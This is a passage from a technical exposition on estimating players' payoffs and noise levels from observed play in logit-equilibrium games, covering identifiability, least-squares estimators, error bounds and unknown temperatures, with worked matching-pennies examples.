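This works better when the frequencies are further apart. At τ = 1 they differ by 0.098, but at τ = 0.1 they differ by only 0.016, so the equations are almost identical and small errors in the frequencies change the answer a lot. Very high temperatures also bring the frequencies together, because both players approach an even mix.

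When two heads and two tails pay the same, noise doesn't help an observer determine the weights at any temperature. The game is then ordinary matching pennies, and both players show heads half the time whatever the stakes. The observer can infer from the equations that θ₁ = θ₂, but not whether both are 1, 1,000 or −1. The rank condition therefore can't be checked from the features alone. It also depends on the play, so it can hold in one game and fail in another that has the same features but different weights.

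### Having enough equations is not sufficient

The rank condition can hold only if d is at most m + n − 2, and it can fail even then because some equations may repeat others. For example, rock-paper-scissors with three unknown stakes, one for each way of winning, gives four equations. But the game is the same from both sides, so the players use the same strategy and player 2's two equations duplicate player 1's. That leaves two independent equations for three stakes.

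The rank condition can also fail because of the features alone. A feature with the same value for every pair of actions drops out of all the differences, so its column in X is zero and the condition fails. It also fails if some weighted sum of the features is constant.

Liao and colleagues simulated both outcomes at τ = 2. In the first set, player 1 had four actions and player 2 had six. The 24 payoffs depended on only two unknown weights, and there were eight equations to find them. As the number of observed rounds grew from a thousand to a million, the estimated payoffs approached the true ones.

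In the second set, both players had six actions and there were six weights. The ten equations outnumbered the weights, but the rank condition failed. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones even with a million rounds, although the play they predicted got steadily closer to the true play.

Predicting the original play well is weak evidence that the payoffs are right. All three games in the table above match that play perfectly, but they give different predictions for what happens when a prize changes. Liao and colleagues take the close match in play as a sign that the estimates are still a valid explanation of the players' behaviour. This is true of behaviour in the game observed, but the match doesn't show that the estimates would predict behaviour after a prize changes.

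When many sets of weights fit, Liao and colleagues suggest taking the smallest, as measured by the sum of their squares. This is a standard choice in statistics, and it prevents needlessly large weights and makes the calculation more stable. It can also remove the strategic part of the game. If the observer of the coin game treats all four payoffs as unknown weights, the smallest solution is

[[0.199, −0.244], [0.244, −0.199]].

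This is nearly the middle game of the table with a constant subtracted. Its interaction is about −0.0003, while the true value is 5. Something similar happens whenever both players mix almost evenly, because interaction then has little effect on average payoffs, so the smallest solution includes almost none of it. The rule is a reasonable way to choose a representative of the feasible set, but there's no reason to think real games have small payoffs or little interaction.

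### Assuming that rewards simply add up

Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stronger assumption, which goes back to work on multi-step games in the 1980s. They call a reward linearly separable if it is the sum of one term that depends on player 1's action and another that depends on player 2's. An example is a diving contest in which each diver chooses a dive, the dives are scored independently, and player 1's payoff is their own score minus player 2's.

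Player 2's term is then the same for all of player 1's actions, so it drops out of the comparison between them. If R(a) is player 1's term,

R(a) − R(1) = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)).

Player 2's term follows from ν in the same way, with the sign reversed. Freihaut and Ramponi get this result from a system of m equations in player 1's m terms. The system has rank m − 1, so the rewards are identifiable up to a constant.

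In the notation above, assuming separability means setting the interaction part to zero. This removes all (m − 1)(n − 1) free dimensions and is right for the divers. For the coin game, it gives the middle column of the table, where nobody cares about matching.

The observer can't detect this mistake from the play. Any pair of strategies in which every action has positive probability is the equilibrium of some separable game, so a separable model fits every possible observation perfectly. The justification for assuming separability has to come from knowledge of how the payoffs arise. The assumption also leaves little strategic interaction in a one-shot game, since each player has a best action that doesn't depend on what the other does. It is less drastic in games with many steps, where the players' actions can still interact through their effect on what happens next.

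The feature assumption is usually better for this reason. It can include properties that depend on both actions, such as whether the coins match, and it may leave spare equations that can reveal a mistake. But the interaction part still comes from an assumption. In the two-unknown version of the coin game, the observer learned about matching only because the rules had already fixed how the payoffs from mismatches compare.

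### Why a single agent is easier

We can infer much more about rewards when there is only a single agent. If one noisy player with no opponent makes a one-shot choice, the logit formula gives the reward for each action a as τ log π(a) plus an unknown constant shared by all actions, where π(a) is the probability of choosing a.

Ambiguity appears for single agents when they make a sequence of decisions. Cao and colleagues study an agent that moves between states and discounts rewards received one step later by a factor γ. They show that the rewards consistent with its behaviour are exactly those of the form

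r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, E denotes the expected value, and v can be any function of the state. The function v turns out to be the value of being in each state, including all future rewards and entropy bonuses. The behaviour doesn't reveal it, so there is one free number per state. With ten states and four actions, for example, there are 40 unknown rewards, the behaviour determines 30 numbers, and ten remain free.

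When decisions are sequential, an observer has difficulty separating immediate rewards from later ones, since an agent may choose an action for either. A one-shot game has no later rewards, and the difficulty there is separating the effects of the two players' actions.

For single agents, a second set of observations can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose two agents have the same reward function but discount the future differently or act in environments that respond differently to their actions. Cao and colleagues prove that their behaviour together determines the reward up to a constant, provided the two problems differ enough. This condition is hard to check because it refers to all possible value functions.

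*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces this condition with an equivalent one on the rank of a matrix. The unknowns are the two agents' value functions, which together have 2S values if there are S states. An observer who knows the discount factors and how actions change the state can write down a matrix with 2S columns and compute its rank. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2S − 1.

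Rolland and colleagues also find a common case in which no number of agents is enough. It arises when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. A bonus for every sunny day would not change what any agent does, so we can't tell from behaviour whether the bonus exists. This is fairly harmless in practice, since we can predict the agents' choices without knowing about the bonus. The interaction part of a game is different, because it affects choices as soon as the opponent's behaviour changes.

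Rolland and colleagues show that known features also help an observer infer a single agent's reward. As in games, exact recovery is possible if the features cannot represent a reward that is the same everywhere. Otherwise, the observer can at best recover the reward up to a constant.

The idea of using a second environment also carries over to games, because player 2's strategy is part of player 1's environment. Observing player 1 against a different opponent therefore gives new equations for the same payoffs.

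## Estimating payoffs from a finite record of play

So far the observer has known both players' strategies exactly. In practice an observer has a list of rounds, and the share of heads in 1,000 rounds of the coin game typically differs from the true probability by one or two percentage points. An error of that size can be harmless, or it can make a player who wants to match look like one who wants to mismatch, depending largely on how noisy the players are.

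### Counting actions, then solving

Liao and colleagues estimate payoffs in two steps. The observer first counts how often each player chose each action and divides by the number of rounds, N. These frequencies then replace the true probabilities in the linear equations, both in the averages on the left and in the log-ratios on the right. If X̂ is the resulting matrix of coefficients and ŷ the list of right-hand sides, the estimated weights θ̂ are the ones that minimise

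‖X̂θ − ŷ‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two sides. This is ordinary least squares. When the columns of X̂ are independent, the solution is θ̂ = (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹X̂ᵀŷ.

Suppose two players play 1,000 rounds of the coin game at τ = 1. Player 2 shows heads 391 times, exactly as expected, but player 1 shows heads 500 times instead of the expected 489. A difference of 11 is well within ordinary chance variation, since the standard deviation of the count is about 16.

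If the observer knows every payoff except the one for two heads, whose true value is 2, player 1's equation now gives 2.12 and player 2's gives 1.89. Least squares on both equations gives 1.97, so the spare equation has improved the estimate. The version with two unknowns, where a mismatch pays 0 and the true payoffs for matches are 3 and 2, has no spare equation, and the estimates are 2.48 and 1.59. The eleven extra heads have lowered both estimates by roughly a fifth.

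The main advantage of this method is that it requires little computation, because the observer never has to solve the game. The alternative is to try many candidate payoff matrices, compute the equilibrium of each, and keep the one that makes the record most probable. That generally makes better use of the data but takes more computation.

Economists who study competing firms face the same choice. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of their methods, describes two-step estimators as very attractive because they reduce computation so much. It also warns that an imprecise first step can seriously bias the estimated payoffs. The frequencies estimated in that step enter the equations through logarithms and also multiply the unknowns, so errors in them don't simply average out.

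In 2002 Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed a remedy in which the estimated payoffs are used to recompute how often each action should occur, the payoffs are estimated again, and the two steps are repeated. According to the survey, this can increase the bias in games, and the estimates may converge to the wrong payoffs even with unlimited data. In the recomputing step, each player responds to the other's latest estimated frequencies, much as in the alternation that failed to find the coin game's equilibrium at τ = 1.

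### How the error shrinks with more data

When the rank condition holds, Liao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Q̂ − Q‖² ≤ C (m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)) / N.

The left side is the sum of the squared errors over all the payoffs, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on N. The error itself therefore shrinks like 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. According to this formula, doubling the number of actions for both players also requires about four times as many rounds.

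A rough calculation explains the m². If player 1 uses all m actions about equally often, each has a frequency near 1/m, and the logarithm of that frequency has a sampling variance of about m/N. Player 1 contributes about m equations, so their squared errors add up to order m²/N.

The constant C matters a great deal, though, because the proof has it growing with τ² and with the inverse square of the smallest action probability. With m actions, the smallest probability can't be more than 1/m, so C grows at least as fast as m². The proof also treats the total size of the features over all mn pairs of actions as a constant, although it normally grows with the game. So m² + n² is a poor guide to how many rounds a large game needs, although the 1/N rate still holds.

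C also grows as the columns of X come closer to being linearly dependent, which is measured by the smallest singular value of X. For example, in the coin game with two unknown payoffs, the players' probabilities of heads differ by only 0.016 at τ = 0.1, which is about the standard error of each estimated frequency after 1,000 rounds. In about 23% of records of this length, the two frequencies come out in the wrong order. Both estimated payoffs for a match are then negative, so the observer concludes that player 1 is trying to mismatch. At τ = 1 this mistake almost never happens.

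### Rare actions dominate the error

If a player chooses an action with probability p, the logarithm of its observed frequency has a standard error of about

√((1 − p)/(Np)).

With 1,000 observations, the standard error of an action's log-frequency is about 0.05 if the action has a probability of 30%, and about 0.31 if it has a probability of 1%. The observer expects to see the rarer action ten times, but could easily see it seven or thirteen times. The observer would need about 42 times as many rounds to measure the rarer action's log-frequency as precisely as the common one's.

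These errors, multiplied by τ, become errors in the estimated payoffs. Since players rarely choose bad actions, the observer learns least about how bad the worst actions are. Least squares makes this worse by giving every equation the same weight, including those that depend on a handful of observations. Giving less weight to the noisier equations would help. So would using an action the player chooses often as the reference, because errors in the reference action's frequency affect all of that player's equations. Liao and colleagues always use the first action on the list, which could be a rare one.

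If an action never occurs in the record, its log-frequency is minus infinity and the method fails. An action with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 rounds. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that the errors in the frequencies are smaller than the smallest action probability. A common fix is to add a small number to every count, but the choice of number affects the estimates. Adding 1 instead of 1/2 to a count of zero raises the estimated payoff of that action by about 0.69τ. Leaving out the missing action's equation is safer if the remaining equations are enough to determine the weights.

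### How much noise is most informative

Both very precise and very noisy players are hard to learn from. The simplest example is a player who chooses between two actions, one of which is worth Δ more than the other, when the observer knows τ. If the player chooses the better action with probability p, the logit formula gives

Δ = τ log(p/(1 − p)).

The observed frequency of the better action has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). A small error in p changes log(p/(1 − p)) by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying these together, and then by τ, gives the standard error of the estimated gap:

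τ/√(Np(1 − p)) = 2τ cosh(Δ/2τ)/√N.

Here cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, which is 1 at x = 0 and grows exponentially as x gets large. The factor 2τ dominates when τ is large, because payoffs then barely affect the player's choices, and the cosh term dominates when τ is small, because the player then almost never chooses the worse action.

To find the best τ, write x = Δ/2τ and set the derivative to zero. This gives x tanh x = 1, so x is about 1.20 and τ is about 0.42Δ. The player then chooses the better action about 92% of the time. The table shows how many rounds the observer needs for a standard error of one tenth of Δ:

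| τ | Better action chosen | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1Δ | 99.995% | 22,000 |
| 0.2Δ | 99.3% | 600 |
| 0.42Δ | 92% | 230 |
| Δ | 73% | 510 |
| 2Δ | 62% | 1,700 |
| 10Δ | 52% | 40,000 |

The top row is too optimistic. In 22,000 rounds the worse action would appear only about once on average, and the standard error formula isn't reliable with so few occurrences.

The same problem arises in planning experiments. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015), a review, notes that settings where nearly all or nearly none of the responses are positive provide little information about the parameters. In its standard example, the best design uses two settings, with response rates of about 18% and 82%. These rates are less extreme than 92% because the experimenter has to estimate the midpoint of the curve as well as its slope. The best settings depend on the unknown parameters, and a design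 that works for a range of parameter values typically needs more than two settings.

The same difficulty arises with payoffs, because the best τ depends on Δ, which the observer is trying to find. A player with many actions also has many gaps, and a τ that suits one can be poor for another. At τ = 0.42, which is ideal for measuring a gap of 1, the player would take more than a billion rounds, on average, to choose an action that is worse by 10.

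Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar pattern for single agents that make a sequence of decisions. They generated 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, simulated an agent's behaviour under each of 64 possible rewards, and computed how much probability an ideal observer would give to the true reward. After 30 steps, the observer inferred the reward more accurately from a logit agent at τ = 0.1 than from a perfectly rational agent, though inference tended to get worse when the noise was very low or very high. They also prove that logit behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect rationality. But the observer has to model the noise correctly. When the simulated agents had systematic biases and the observer treated them as merely noisy, inference could be worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour.

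In a game, τ also affects the opponent's play, and therefore the coefficients of the equations. In the coin game with two unknowns, the estimated payoff for two heads after 1,000 rounds has a standard error of about 4.1 at τ = 0.1, 1.0 at τ = 0.5, 0.8 at τ = 1, 1.2 at τ = 2 and 5.0 at τ = 5. The best noise level is again in the middle, but since the true payoff is 3, even there the estimate is rough.

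### Keeping every set of weights that fits

When the rank condition fails, least squares has no unique solution to find. Liao and colleagues instead estimate the feasible set. They keep every θ that satisfies

‖X̂θ − ŷ‖² ≤ κ and ‖θ‖² ≤ M.

The threshold κ allows for sampling error. Even the true weights don't satisfy the estimated equations exactly, so a threshold of zero would usually exclude them. But if κ is too large, the set includes weights that fit the play badly. The limit M keeps the set bounded, and has to come from prior knowledge of how large the payoffs could be.

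Ordinary matching pennies gives an example of such a set. Suppose a mismatch pays 0, two heads pay θ₁ and two tails pay θ₂, and both players have shown heads exactly half the time. Both equations then become ½θ₁ − ½θ₂ = 0, and the first condition becomes |θ₁ − θ₂| ≤ √(2κ), which is a strip around the line θ₁ = θ₂. With M = 4, each payoff ranges from about −1.41 to 1.41 along this line. More data make the strip thinner but no shorter, so it always includes games in which player 1 wants to mismatch.

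Liao and colleagues prove that if κ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, with a large enough constant, the set contains all the feasible weights with high probability. They measure its accuracy by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. With probability at least 1 − δ, this distance is at most of order

√((m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ))/N),

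so it falls like 1/√N. Virk and colleagues use the same construction when τ is unknown, as long as it lies within known bounds.

The theorem's formula for κ depends on the smallest true action probabilities, which the observer doesn't know. Liao and colleagues set κ = 1,000/N in their simulations. This seems reasonable for the larger of their two games, in which each player has six actions and τ = 2. If the players use all their actions about equally often, errors in the log-ratios add about 480/N to the sum of squares at the true weights, so the threshold κ is about twice the typical error. If some actions are rarer, κ could easily be too small.

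### Why the payoffs failed to converge

Liao and colleagues ran the simulations described earlier 100 times at each record length N, up to a million rounds. In the four-by-six game, where the rank condition holds, the true weights were 0.8 and −0.6. The errors in the weights and payoffs both fell at close to the predicted rate of 1/√N, so a thousand times as much data made them about 32 times smaller.

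In the six-by-six game, with M = 4, the method returned one set of weights from the confidence set. The payoffs did not converge, but the predicted play had to converge to the true play as κ shrank, because every θ in the confidence set nearly satisfies the equilibrium equations and each payoff matrix has only one equilibrium.

The payoffs' failure to converge is harder to explain, because there were ten equations for six unknowns, which would almost always be enough if the features were chosen at random. Liao and colleagues give the number of features but don't describe them, so the cause isn't clear. Some weighted sum of the features may be the same for every pair of actions, in which case no amount of data would help.

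Another possibility is that play was too close to uniform. If both players mix evenly over six actions, a feature such as "both chose the same action" averages 1/6 whichever action either player chooses, so it drops out of the equations. At τ = 2 and with weights below 1, play may well have been nearly even. Such a feature would then have a very small effect, and its weight would be identifiable in principle but hard to estimate. Even at a million rounds, the threshold allows the weights to move by 2 in any direction in which the singular value of X is below about 0.016. The true weights have a length of only 1.45, so an error of that size would look much like a failure of the rank condition.

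An observer can distinguish these cases by computing the smallest singular value of X̂ as the record grows. If the features are dependent, this value is exactly zero from the start. If the players' true strategies make the equations dependent, sampling error makes the value positive at first, but it shrinks towards zero like 1/√N. If the weights are only hard to estimate, the value levels off at a small positive number.

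Taking the smallest weights that fit doesn't solve the problem either. Liao and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the smallest feasible weights at a rate of 1/√N, but their theorem assumes that the equations are independent. Independence requires at least as many weights as equations, so the theorem doesn't cover their six-by-six game.

A computer generated all of these data by drawing actions from the exact equilibrium of a known game, and the method was given the correct features and the correct τ. The simulations therefore test the statistics but not the model of behaviour. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) reports a harder test, estimating payoff parameters from 108 recorded sessions of twelve different two-by-two games and comparing them with the true values. A method that combines noisy choice with regret had smaller errors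 than one that assumes equilibrium play, both in constant-sum games (which are zero-sum apart from a constant) and in the others. When players are not in equilibrium, more rounds won't remove the error that comes from assuming they are.

### How much data exact equilibrium play requires

Barbara and colleagues study the same estimation problem without the logit model. For exact Nash play, they assume that each action a player uses has probability at least π_min, a known constant. Without this assumption, no finite record is enough in the worst case, as we saw earlier.

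Their method is simple. The observer counts frequencies and returns every payoff matrix for which those frequencies are an exact equilibrium. For games with n actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the true feasible set, with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Barbara and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

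The first term is the time it takes to see every action the players use. For example, an action played 1% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing within about 300 rounds. The second term is the time it takes, once the observer knows which actions are in use, to estimate their frequencies accurately enough.

The second term grows with n, whereas Liao and colleagues' bound grows with n². The two results measure error differently, so the bounds aren't directly comparable, but the estimate based on exact equilibrium play is more stable. Under such play, all the actions a player uses must have the same expected payoff, so the observer makes no use of how rare an action is and never takes the logarithm of a small frequency. The estimate is also less informative, since the set it converges to always includes the all-zero matrix.

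Barbara and colleagues also consider approximate equilibria, in which neither player could gain more than α by changing strategy. Noisy players in a quantal response equilibrium fit this description because a player with n actions could gain at most τ log n. An observer could therefore set α = τ log n and do without the logit formula. This approach needs no minimum action probability. When ε is small, the number of rounds required is of order (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α), which is again the best possible rate.

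The tolerance α removes the sudden change in the feasible set when a rare action appears. Suppose a player chooses between two actions and uses the worse one with probability π. The player loses π times the payoff gap on average, so the gap can be at most α/π. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 2, and an action with probability below α/2 limits it no further. Just above α/2, small changes in π affect this limit. The observer must measure such small probabilities accurately, so the required number of rounds grows like 1/α.

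An observer who sees the worse action 5% of the time can therefore conclude only that the gap is at most 20α. Under the logit model with a known τ, the same frequency implies a gap of τ log 19, or about 2.9τ.

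## When the players' noise level is unknown

So far the observer has known τ, like a developer who trained both players and chose the weight on entropy. An outsider watching rival firms' pricing algorithms wouldn't know it, and neither would anyone watching people. Without τ, the observer can't tell careful players with little at stake from careless players with a lot at stake.

### Only the ratio of payoffs to noise matters

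Payoffs appear in the logit formulas only after division by τ, so multiplying every payoff and τ by the same positive number changes neither the formulas nor the equilibrium. The coin game at τ = 1 therefore produces the same play as a coin game with ten times the payoffs at τ = 10. Watching more rounds doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because both pairs of players would produce any given record with the same probability.

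Researchers who use the logit formula to study shoppers and commuters have long known about this. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, told marketing researchers that the unit of utility in these models is inversely related to the variance of the errors, which they thought few people recognised. If two groups of shoppers want the same things but one chooses more noisily, its estimated weights are smaller, so it appears to care less. Researchers commonly set the noise level to 1 and estimate everything else relative to it. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, warns that a scale still exists even if the data can't identify it, and that this is particularly important when applying the model.

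How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. In the version of the coin game where a mismatch pays 0, two heads pay θ₁ and two tails pay θ₂, the two equations give θ₁/τ = 3 and θ₂/τ = 2 when τ is unknown. The observer can still conclude that player 1 wants to match, and that a match on heads is worth 1.5 times as much as a match on tails. If the prize for two heads doubles, θ₁/τ becomes 6 whatever τ is, and the observer can correctly predict that player 1 will show heads with probability 0.417.

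But an observer who hears only that the prize has gone up by 3 dollars can't predict how play will change without knowing τ. If τ is 1 dollar, the old prize was 3 dollars and has doubled. If τ is 10 dollars, the old prize was 30 dollars and has risen by a tenth, so player 1's probability of heads should fall only from 0.489 to 0.483. The observer also can't say how much money player 2 loses through noise, since the earlier figure of 0.17 per round becomes 0.17τ.

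### Fixing the length of the weights

Virk and colleagues propose a way to estimate the weights and the temperature together, which they call Blind Inverse Game Theory. Let z be the list of log-ratios without the factor τ (and with the sign reversed for player 2, as before). The equilibrium equations are then

Xθ = τz.

The observer counts actions to get the estimates X̂ and ẑ, and uses least squares to estimate the ratio θ/τ:

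û = (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹X̂ᵀẑ.

To separate θ from τ, Virk and colleagues assume that the observer knows the length of θ, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If this length is C, the estimates are

τ̂ = C/‖û‖ and θ̂ = τ̂û.

In the coin game with two unknown payoffs, û is (3, 2) when the observer knows the strategies exactly, with length √13 ≈ 3.61. An observer who knows that the true payoffs also have length √13 correctly gets τ̂ = 1. One who assumes a length of 1 gets τ̂ = 0.28 and payoffs of 0.83 and 0.55. These are much too small, but the first is still 1.5 times the second.

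Virk and colleagues prove that, given the length of θ, both θ and τ are identifiable if and only if X has rank d and play is not uniform. Liao and colleagues need the same rank condition when τ is known. Under this condition, play determines θ/τ, and the length of θ then lets us separate θ from τ. Uniform play makes every log-ratio zero, so if X has rank d, the weights must be zero too. Players with zero weights mix evenly at any temperature, so their play cannot identify τ.

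Weights with a known positive length can't all be zero. So if the rank condition holds and the observer is right about the length, play can't be uniform, and requiring non-uniform play adds nothing. The requirement is still useful as a check, because an observer who sees exactly uniform play knows that one of the other assumptions has failed.

Knowing the length doesn't make up for a failure of the rank condition. In ordinary matching pennies, where both matches pay the same, the observer learns only that θ₁ = θ₂. With a known length C, the two payoffs could both be C/√2 or both be −C/√2, and τ could be anything.

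When the conditions hold, the error shrinks at the same rate as with a known τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, once N is large enough,

‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ K √((m + n) log(1/δ)/N),

and the error in τ̂ has a bound of the same form. The constant K depends on much the same things as the constant in the earlier bound. In simulations, the errors in θ and τ fell in proportion to N to the power −0.49 and −0.48, very close to the predicted −0.5. Virk and colleagues also extend the method to games with many steps.

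### What the main experiment compares

To show that the method is needed, Virk and colleagues simulated random games with ten actions per player and five features. They scaled the true weights to length 1 and set τ to 2. After 10,000 rounds, they compared their method with that of Liao and colleagues, which needs a value for τ. The errors are averages over 50 trials:

| What the observer uses | Error in θ |
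|---|---|
| The true length of θ | 0.124 |
| The true temperature, τ = 2 | 0.140 |
| A wrong temperature, τ = 1 | 0.503 |
| A wrong temperature, τ = 4 | 1.045 |

The wrong temperatures give large errors because they rescale the estimate. All four estimates start from the same û and differ only in what they multiply it by, so the relative weights are unaffected. Assuming τ = 1 instead of 2 halves the estimate. Halving a vector of length 1 gives an error of 0.5 even with unlimited data, and doubling it gives an error of 1. Adding the sampling error from the run with the true temperature gives expected errors of about 0.50 and 1.04, almost exactly what Virk and colleagues found.

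The blind method avoids this error because it uses the fact that θ has length 1. An observer who assumed τ = 1 but also knew the length could rescale their estimate and get the blind method's answer. So the experiment shows that knowing the length is about as useful as knowing the temperature, not that anyone can recover the scale of the payoffs from play alone.

The blind method does slightly better than the method with the true temperature, which the known length can also explain. With five weights, the estimate can be wrong in five independent directions. An error along one of these, the direction of θ itself, makes the estimate too long or too short, and fixing the length removes that error. If the errors are about equally large in all directions, the total error should fall to √(4/5) of its value, from 0.140 to 0.125.

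Without outside knowledge, the method recovers only the direction of θ, or how much each feature counts relative to the others. Virk and colleagues confirm this in games with 20 actions per player and eight features, where the true length of θ was 5 and the assumed length ranged from 0.5 to 50. The error in direction stayed low, while the estimated temperature rose in proportion to the assumed length. This follows from the method, which uses the assumed length only in the last step, after least squares has determined the direction.

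Virk and colleagues also tested what happens when the observer leaves out one of the five features. The errors in the remaining weights and in the predicted play both fell as the observer saw more play. They conclude that the method still works for modelling behaviour. But predicting play is easy in these games because the players mix almost evenly. A typical payoff is about 1 in size, but averaging over ten opposing actions and dividing by τ = 2 leaves differences of only about 0.2, so most actions have probabilities between 8% and 12%. An observer who knew nothing and predicted 10% for every action would misplace only about 6% of each player's probability.

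The length of θ also depends on the units in which the observer measures the features. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) gives the example of a travel-choice model, where measuring time in hours instead of minutes multiplies the time coefficient by 60 but leaves the model unchanged. For two rival shops, measuring the price gap in cents instead of dollars divides its weight by 100. If the observer assumes a length of 1 with either unit, the estimated temperature τ depends on the unit chosen, even though the shops behave the same way. A length of 1 is therefore a reasonable convention for reporting relative weights, but it gives no reason to believe the estimated τ.

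### Finding a real unit

It's hard to see how anyone would know the length of θ without knowing the weights. Knowing some of the payoffs is more realistic, and it can be enough. Suppose the observer of the original coin game knows every payoff except x, the one for two heads, and doesn't know τ. The two equations are

0.391 (x + 1) − 1.218 = −0.045τ

0.489 (x + 1) − 1.022 = 0.443τ,

and apart from rounding, the solution is x = 2 and τ = 1. The three known payoffs supply the unit. The price is that there is no longer a spare equation to check the assumptions with.

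Economists often take the unit from something that people pay or give up. Hess explains that fixing the coefficient on cost at −1 expresses all the other coefficients in money, and the noise level then becomes a parameter to estimate. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes how research on school choice does the same with distance, so that preferences are measured by how far students are willing to travel. For the two shops, the observer could include profit in dollars as a feature with a weight of 1, if confident that profit is what the shops care about.

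An observer who can intervene has another option. Suppose an outsider pays player 1 a bonus δ for choosing action a, whatever player 2 does, and player 2 keeps playing as before. The expected payoff of a rises by δ and nothing else changes, so

new log-ratio − old log-ratio = δ/τ.

Dividing δ by the observed shift gives τ, and the observer doesn't need to know the original payoffs. In the coin game at τ = 1, a bonus of 0.5 for heads raises player 1's probability of heads from 0.489 to 0.612, a shift of 0.5 in the log-ratio. With 1,000 rounds before the bonus and 1,000 after, the shift has a standard error of about 0.09, so the estimate of τ is typically off by 18%. A bonus of 2 reduces this to about 6%.

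If player 2 reacts, the formula no longer holds. In the new equilibrium, player 2 shows heads less often (0.332 instead of 0.391). This makes heads less attractive to player 1, who now shows it with probability 0.540. The log-ratio then shifts by only 0.205, and an observer who ignored player 2's reaction would conclude that τ is about 2.4. The observer can avoid this error by also recording player 2's new strategy and combining the equations from before and after the bonus. If the observer knows that mismatches pay the same, these four equations determine both unknown payoffs and τ.

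All this assumes that τ doesn't change with the stakes, and the evidence for that is poor. Under the logit formula, quadrupling every payoff has the same effect as dividing τ by four, so in the coin game at τ = 2 it should lower player 1's probability of heads from 0.517 to 0.449. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, 1999) tested predictions of this kind in two-by-two games and found little support for them. If people become noisier in proportion to the stakes, for example, multiplying the payoffs has no effect on their play, and a temperature measured at one level of stakes is wrong at another.

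Language models may be even less predictable. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They multiplied the penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. This changed how often the models cooperated, and the direction of the change often differed between models. An observer therefore can't assume that a unit measured with small payoffs still applies when the payoffs are large. Sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model generates text, is a second source of randomness. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) note in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* that a model's fitted noise level is confounded with this setting.

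### Players with different temperatures

Virk and colleagues assume that both players have the same temperature, but an experienced player may well be less noisy than a beginner. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the temperatures of players 1 and 2. The equilibrium is still unique as long as both are positive. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) proves this for a broad class of competitive games that includes all two-player zero-sum games.

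If X₁ and z₁ contain the rows for player 1, and X₂ and z₂ the rows for player 2, the equations become

X₁θ = τ₁z₁ and X₂θ = τ₂z₂.

There are now d + 2 unknowns: the d weights and the two temperatures. Multiplying a solution by any positive number gives another solution, so the observer can at best determine the unknowns up to a common factor, which takes d + 1 independent equations. The observer then knows the relative weights and the ratio of the two temperatures. Finding enough independent equations should rarely be a problem in the ten-action games above, because there are 18 equations and only six are needed.

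The coin game with two unknown payoffs has only two equations and would need three. Every pair of positive temperatures fits the play, with

θ₁ = 0.24τ₁ + 2.76τ₂ and θ₂ = 0.23τ₁ + 1.77τ₂.

Both payoffs are positive whatever the temperatures are, so the observer still learns that player 1 wants to match. But θ₁ could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.56 times θ₂. If player 2's temperature is a tenth of player 1's, the true ratio θ₁/θ₂ is 1.27, but an observer who assumes equal temperatures will infer 1.5. Wrongly assuming equal temperatures therefore distorts the relative weights, whereas using the wrong value for a shared τ changes only the scale.

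Suppose the observer knows in advance that a match on heads is worth 1.5 times a match on tails. That leaves one unknown weight, so two equations are enough. Player 1's equation gives θ₂ = 2τ₁ and player 2's gives θ₂ = 2τ₂, so the temperatures are equal. However, estimating their ratio to within 10% would take about half a million rounds, because player 1 is almost indifferent between heads and tails in this equilibrium, and a nearly indifferent player mixes almost evenly at any temperature.

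Even a precise estimate gives the ratio of the players' noise levels only if the game is exactly zero-sum. If player 2 loses 2 dollars for every dollar player 1 gains, player 2's log-ratios are twice as large as they would be in a zero-sum game against the same strategy. An observer who assumes the game is zero-sum will then estimate player 2's noise level at half its true value. Competing firms rarely gain exactly what their rivals lose, so a firm that seems less noisy than its rival may just have more at stake.

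## Games played over many steps

In every game so far, one round has had no effect on the next. But when rival shops compete, a shop that cuts its price today sells stock that it can't sell tomorrow, so its price reflects both today's profit and the value of its remaining stock. Liao and colleagues give a similar example of retailers who set prices and manage inventory over several periods.

In a game played over many steps, as with a single agent, the observer has to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to later. One-shot methods can at best recover the sum of the two. To recover the immediate reward alone, the observer must also learn how actions change the situation.

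### The regularised Markov game

A Markov game has S states, each describing everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as how much stock each shop has left. At each step h, both players see the current state s and choose actions a and b at the same time. Player 1 gains the reward r_h(s,a,b) and player 2 loses it. The game then moves to a new state s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a,b). It ends after H steps, and one complete run is called an episode.

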